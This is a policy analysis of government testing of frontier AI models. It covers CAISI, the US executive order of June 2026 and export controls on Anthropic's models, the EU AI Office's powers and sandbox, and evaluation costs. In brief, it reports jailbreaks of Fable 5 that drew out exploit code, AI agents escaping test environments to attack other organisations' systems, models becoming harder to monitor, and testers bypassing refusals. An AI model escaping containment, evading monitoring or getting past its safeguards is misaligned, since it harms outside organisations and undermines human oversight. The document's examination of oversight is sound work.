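| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

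GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results showed its model performing on par with American models about two months old. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind and roughly equal to GPT-5. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model nearly matched its rivals in science and mathematics but fell well behind on the hacking challenges and on PortBench. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers could not have trained their models on its tasks.

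The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. Its published method gave each field equal weight, so the single hacking benchmark counted as much as three mathematics competitions combined. If every benchmark had counted equally, the gap would probably have been smaller. CAISI also partly estimated DeepSeek's hacking score, because it ran only some of the tasks.

The report covers the model's ability and cost, but not how easily someone could bypass its safeguards. CAISI had examined security in an earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in that area too.

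### Money, leadership and publication

By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

CAISI also lacks money and stable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director and was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

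Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political officials could change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

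Both could happen. In Britain, AISI also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but it kept publishing test results, including unflattering ones about its partners. If CAISI did the same, outsiders could more easily notice when political pressure had changed a conclusion, a check they would not have if the agency reported privately to the White House and published nothing.

CAISI may get some help from the companies it tests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, along with technical staff to work beside the evaluators. This could let CAISI, which has $10 million a year, run tests it could not otherwise afford. It would also make the agency partly dependent on a developer whose products it is supposed to test.

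Some problems with testing would remain even with more money. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

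Trump's executive order on frontier models gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and did not name CAISI. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things.

The executive order required agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. The Commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only consulted on the design of the process. An earlier draft of the order left Commerce out of the consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence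 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

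The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come before a public one. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing at the beginning of September, two months before the public launch.

But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer just a week, far less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The draft order had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He added that the order was meant for models with a big jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not for every new version.

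The narrow focus on hacking makes the order easier to carry out but leaves gaps. The order would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Secrecy is another problem. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. One reason to keep the tests secret is that a developer could train a model to do well, or badly, on tasks the developer had seen. That reason applies less to the threshold, because the government could publish a general description of the ability it is worried about without revealing any test questions.

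The order also promises developers confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection for their intellectual property. But its final section states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer that wanted a remedy for a leak would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

Section 3 of the order addresses the industry's main fear by not authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expects that a voluntary system could become an unofficial requirement if most companies join. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported the testing but warned that the administration should not use it to punish companies for political reasons.

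A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### How two models went offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

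*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Under the letter, no foreign national could use either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

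The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. But Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

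Taking Fable 5 offline protected very little if Anthropic is right, because an attacker could have used another model. But if the Fox Business account is right, any user could have obtained abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. A published CAISI evaluation would have helped outsiders decide which account to believe.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applies to the old safeguards too, it weakens the case for the restrictions. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no results from the tests.

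The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models.

OpenAI was affected too. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a preview for government-approved partners after a request from the administration. By the end of June, the government was helping to decide who could use the newest models of two leading developers, several weeks before the framework for choosing "trusted partners" was ready.

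### The legal basis

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export", which is why the letter could apply to Anthropic's own employees in California.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of computer chips to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader and covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export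 controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to do this. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more doubtful. One rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to people from every other country as well, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit better.

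The essay also suggests that Anthropic might rely on the export rules' exception for widely distributed software. Whether that would cover Fable 5 is debatable, because its users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and never receive the model itself. This also complicates the government's case, because the department was applying laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to people who merely used a model, as Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains.

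The procedure was also unusual. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. In June, members of Congress had asked the department whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they wrote that the statute required public comment and a review by several agencies for a general rule. A private letter to one company is much faster than that process, but it gives other developers no rule to follow.

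### How voluntary is the system?

The June order and the letter to Anthropic are legally consistent. The order's licensing clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3 and does not affect export law. The government could therefore still require a licence for two new models ten days after ruling out a licensing system for such models.

The system remains voluntary in the sense that no law required Anthropic to submit Fable 5 for testing. The government restricted the model because of a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's business partners, not because Anthropic had refused a test. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years.

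But the government's requests now carry more weight. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Both episodes came before the White House's September request about AISI.

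When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards).

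Some of this pressure may be specific to Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might hesitate if the government could switch off its main products at any time. Another developer might have more room to refuse, but the GPT-5.6 case suggests that it would still not have much.

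The main difficulty for developers is uncertainty. A firm in the FCA's sandbox can get a "no enforcement action" letter, but NIST describes no such protection in CAISI's agreements. A developer could cooperate with every test, release its model and still receive a letter from the Commerce Department. A licensing law would be more demanding, but it could set out what a developer must prove, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal.

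An advantage of informal powers is that the government can act within hours if someone discovers a danger after release. This matters because no pre-deployment test will find every flaw. But an emergency power works best with a clear standard for using it. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it.

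The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work. With a scoring system, the government and the developer would at least have to argue about the same questions. They could still disagree about the facts, and this system comes from a company with an interest in low scores.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

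In late September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to work to prevent their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

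The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

The audits would not replace CAISI's tests, because a model might work exactly as its designers intended and still be able to help a criminal attack a power grid. Independence is also a concern, since AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and don't have to please a client, but that is convincing only if CAISI has enough money and independence to do the work.

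On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, so the Force's conclusions are due by about 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules, but it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The biosecurity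 part could draw attention to a danger that the June order leaves out.

The Force also plans a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not announce a legal duty to report.

In an interview on 12 October, Scott Kupor, one of the leaders, suggested that independent auditors could report to a company's board while the government could still check the results and enforce the law. He added that officials would not simply take the companies' word, according to MeriTalk.

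To check an auditor's results, the government would need its own experts, access to the models and time to test them. CAISI is the obvious agency to do this. But the June order put the NSA in charge of the most sensitive cyber tests, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries that treating AI safety as a national security matter will favour secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA could draw on more secret expertise than CAISI if it did the checking, but the public would probably learn even less about the results.

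## The EU AI Office, which holds evaluation powers and a sandbox mandate

AISI and CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, and the Commission, which it is part of, can fine a developer that refuses. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also had permission to run a regulatory sandbox. But its evaluation powers mainly apply once a model is on the market, and the sandbox would admit AI systems rather than models.

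### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to document them, share information with the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU, must also evaluate them (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

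The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and pass it. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

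The European Commission's enforcement guidance says that developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The AI Office may therefore learn about a frontier model well before its release, but it has no right to test the model at that stage.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers form a sequence, though it does not have to use every step:

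1. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the Member States, and it may appoint outside experts to do the work.
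3. For the evaluation, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

Article 92 does not mention model weights or access to a model with its safeguards turned off. Its phrase about technical means is broad enough to cover both, but a developer could dispute that reading.

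The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, including for refusing access.

### No government test before release

The Act does not generally require developers to submit a model for government testing before release. The developer must evaluate the model, and the AI Office can check that evaluation later.

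Two provisions make it hard for the AI Office to step in before a model reaches the market. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that Article 92 does not cover its unreleased model.

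The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for one compulsory test before sale. It covers high-risk AI systems within the Office's remit that need an outside conformity assessment, mainly biometric ones. A frontier developer that used its own model to build emotion-recognition software might need this assessment for the software, but not for the model. The Commission must delegate the test to a notified body, which the developer pays, so AI Office staff would not run it.

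### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to the Omnibus recitals, such codes give no presumption of conformity, but developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

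The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it will measure risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Before releasing a model, it gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the release is safe enough. The developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval of the report.

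Signatories also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went further in November and called external testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. But Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying that an outsider must do it. The Code contains the clearer commitment to external testing, so a developer that had not signed it could contest her claim.

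For most evaluations, the 20 business days in the Code would give outside testers far more time than they had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months after the Code came out.

The Code also covers a developer's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Those responsible must have enough staff, money, information and compute. Assigning these responsibilities helps the AI Office find out who decided that a model was safe, but it does not give the Office its own measurement of the model.

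### The first requests for information

Until August 2026, the AI Office mostly advised developers. For a year, it held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

It used its enforcement powers for the first time that month, as Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One group went to developers, including some of those with the most advanced models, and covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

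It is unclear whether companies had to reply to the AI Office's August requests for information. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding and dates these to 29 August. But according to Mätzler, a lawyer who writes as a representative of GPAI providers, they went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For AI systems, the Omnibus lets companies ignore a simple request, although they risk a fine if they send a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers GPAI models, does not distinguish simple requests from others, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request under it. Ignoring one of the August letters would therefore have been risky, even if the Commission might have needed a formal decision before imposing a fine.

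The AI Office then turned to the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

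Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents were taking part in tests, which the Act largely exempts if the model is not yet on the market. A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes.

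The official's reading would help the AI Office investigate an accident but not prevent one, because an unreleased model would come under the Act only after it had got out. The exemption protects a developer less if its agents run on a model it already sells, because that model is on the market however the developer uses it internally.

By mid-October the Commission had only requested information and had found no breach of the Act, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to allow stronger enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test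 results.

### Staff and outside help

The EU added 38 people to the AI Office shortly before enforcement began, according to an Associated Press report cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The European Union's proposal for the Omnibus gives the Commission's November 2025 calculation that supervising more AI systems and running an EU-level sandbox would take 53 full-time posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38. If these are the same 38 posts, the AI Office got them for its new work on systems, and the people who evaluate frontier models may have gained little.

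Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030. Neither this target nor the 38 new posts shows how many employees can run technical evaluations rather than review documents or prepare legal cases.

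The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract for evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. Contractors would let the AI Office use specialists without hiring all of them permanently, but it would still need staff who can choose the right tests and notice when a contractor's result is wrong.

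The scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, provides further expertise. Virkkunen met its members in October to discuss the incidents. An alert from the panel can also give the AI Office grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, so independent scientists can influence when the office uses its strongest investigative power.

The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". In practice, what counts as adequate will depend on the EU's annual budget negotiations. The office can recover the cost of supervising AI systems, but only when it finds that a company has broken the rules.

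### The EU-level sandbox

In its 2025 proposal, the Commission said the AI Office would set up a sandbox from 2028. Under the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office "may" establish one but is not required to, and there is no start date. Member States must open their own sandboxes by August 2027.

The sandbox would cover only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, systems built by another company in the model developer's corporate group, and systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under EU law. A system does not have to be high-risk to take part.

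A GPAI model therefore cannot enter the sandbox by itself, but a chat assistant that the developer built on it could. The trial could take place before either went on sale, so AI Office staff would see the model in use before release, though only as part of the assistant and under a plan agreed with the developer. The trial might show how often the assistant gives dangerous advice with its filters on, but not necessarily what the model can do without them.

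The sandbox must give priority to start-ups and other smaller companies, but few of these will qualify. A start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model normally belongs in a national sandbox, because it did not develop the model. The main exceptions are small companies that have their own general-purpose model. Large frontier developers are much more likely to qualify, but they would have to wait behind any smaller applicants.

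The table compares the AI Office's role for a frontier model and for a product that the same developer builds on it.

| Question | GPAI model with systemic risk | AI system built on it by the same developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must someone outside the company test it before release? | No general duty in the Act, though the Code asks for external evaluation | Only some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones |
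| Can the AI Office demand access? | Yes, under Article 92, but its use before release is open to dispute | Yes, for systems it supervises |
| Can the Commission or the AI Office impose fines? | Yes | Yes, and daily penalties for continued refusal to cooperate |
| Can it enter the EU-level sandbox? | Not by itself | Yes, if the AI Office opens one and supervises the system |

The daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. When it supervises a system, the AI Office can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers are much stronger than a sandbox authority usually needs, and a company deciding whether to apply to the sandbox would know that the office advising it had them.

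### Adviser and enforcer in one body

The main argument for giving the AI Office both functions is that evaluating models and running a sandbox require the same rare expertise. Staff who have read a developer's safety and incident reports on a model will understand an assistant built on it more quickly than a national authority new to the model. What they learn in a sandbox trial could also help them choose questions for a later evaluation. Two separate bodies would have to compete for the same few specialists, and the developer would have to explain its model twice.

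A single contact point also makes advice more reliable, because guidance in the EU-level sandbox would come from the office that supervises the product. The Omnibus applies the rules for national sandboxes to the AI Office "where relevant", so a participant that kept to its plan and followed the guidance in good faith should be safe from fines over the system. It is less clear whether this protection would also cover the separate duties for the underlying model.

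The argument against giving one office both roles is that a company may hide its problems from an adviser that can fine it. Suppose a developer finds during a trial that its assistant sometimes helps users write malicious code. An independent adviser could help fix the fault without deciding on penalties. The AI Office could help too, but the finding might lead it to ask why the developer's report on the model had missed the problem. The developer might therefore find it safest to leave that test out of the trial.

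Firms join the FCA's sandbox even though the FCA can punish them, but many of them need its permission to do business. A frontier developer does not need the AI Office's permission, so it can avoid the sandbox and deal with the office only when the law requires it to.

Experience with the AI Office is mixed. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their first agent incidents before making them public. Those briefings came days before the Commission gained its power to fine. In November Virkkunen said that companies were still reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This does not prove that fear of fines made companies less open, since, according to Virkkunen, they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

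The August requests also suggest that companies can gain from talking to the AI Office early. The requests on training data went to companies that had avoided the informal dialogues, which gives others a reason to join next time. But a company that joins to avoid attention could attend every meeting without mentioning its worst test result.

The AI Office also faces a risk, because staff who have spent months advising a developer on safeguards may be slow to conclude that those safeguards break the law. Doing so would mean admitting that their own advice was poor. A separate enforcer, like the one British MPs want alongside AISI, would find it easier to reach that conclusion.

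The Omnibus has several safeguards for companies, but few deal with this conflict. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules on AI systems, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and let it see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents. The company can offer binding commitments to end an investigation, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. These rules make enforcement fairer once it has begun, but they do not stop officials from starting an investigation because of something they saw in a sandbox.

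Article 75a(8) gives sandbox participants little protection. It allows the AI Office to use information it collects through its supervisory powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could keep that information out of a case under another law. But the office can still use the information to enforce the AI Act, and the rule does not cover information that a company volunteers in a sandbox.

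The Omnibus also does not require the AI Office to keep its sandbox staff separate from its investigators. The Office could do so voluntarily, or promise in each sandbox plan not to use a participant's disclosures as grounds for a fine over the model. Without such a promise, the developer with the malicious code problem would have some protection for its assistant but no written assurance about the underlying model.

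## Staff, model access and compute: could a sandbox authority evaluate a frontier model?

Testing a frontier model requires people, equipment and access to the model. The AI Office can demand access, but a sandbox authority usually has no power to do so. Computing time is the cheapest part of a basic test, while experienced testers and privileged access to the model are much harder to get.

### What a frontier evaluation requires

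A government body needs five things to evaluate a frontier model:

- specialist staff, who choose the tests, get the model to do its best and work out why it failed;
- access beyond the public interface, so that filters and refusals do not hide what the model can do;
- compute, because a single attempt at a long test can use 100 million tokens;
- secure premises and computer systems, to protect secret test material and any version of the model without its safeguards;
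- containment, so that the model cannot harm anyone outside the test.

The best public estimate of the staff needed comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It asked members of leading evaluation organisations what CAISI would need and compared their answers with staffing at bodies such as AISI. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version that runs basic evaluations. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field.

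Testing a model takes skill because its score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Testers have to try several setups to find the one in which the model performs best. They also have to check whether the model solved a problem or just tried every possible answer, and whether a faulty question caused a failure.

IFP expects most tests to last for many years once built, but hacking tests have become outdated sooner. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and after testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that such networks would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. A sandbox authority that copied a good hacking test from another body would therefore soon need to replace it.

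Secure premises matter most for weapons-related tests. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies that already have the expertise, such as the Department of Energy. A data protection authority is used to keeping business secrets, but it has little reason to employ people who can judge whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work.

### How access changes the result

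Recent research shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. Much of that effort consists of spending money. Testers usually set a token budget, which caps how much text a model can process in one attempt. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the result because most models soon got stuck.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, extended the work to other subjects. The table combines results from both with results from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on simulated attacks.

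| Test | Change in token budget | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short hacking tasks | 10 million to 50 million | Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with the larger budget |
| Length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, in human working time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 10 million to 100 million | Performance rose by up to 59% |
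| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| HealthBench, a set of health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

In the hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining the next 5.4 points would mean doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

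A tester that stops at 2 million tokens could report that this model is nearly harmless. The paper on simulated attacks reports that the gains required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, so a sandbox authority could get them if it knew to raise the token limit.

The effect of removing safeguards is harder to measure. AISI runs its hacking tests with the developers' cyber filters off, but none of these studies compares the same model with its filters on and off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that AISI got round this by asking again a few times. Asking again is less likely to work when a separate filter checks every answer, as with many closed models.

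Reasoning traces help testers interpret a result. IFP says that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of them, because a score alone may not show what a model can do. For example, a tester who saw only the final answer would record a failure, while the trace could show that the model found the right method and then ran out of tokens.

An authority would also need access after the first test, because a newer version of a model may have capabilities that the earlier one lacked. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. Chance alone could explain that difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial system, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that attack before.

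### What one test would cost

AISI's test of Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack gives a basis for an estimate. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a budget of 100 million tokens for each of the ten attempts, or one billion in total.

AISI has not published a price for those attempts, but it reports that a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, and Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, both put the price of Mythos Preview at five times that of Opus. At that price, each attempt would cost about $425, an average of $4.25 per million tokens.

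IFP puts the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. That is about $1,522 a day, assuming 230 working days a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the model | 10 attempts × 100 million tokens × $4.25 per million | $4,250 |
| Staff | 3 specialists × 20 days × $1,522 | about $91,300 |
| Total | | about $95,550 |

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

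- Every attempt uses its full token budget.
- Mythos Preview reads and writes text in the same proportions as Opus 4.6, since developers charge different prices for the two.
- The authority pays the list price.
- Three specialists work on the test for 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.
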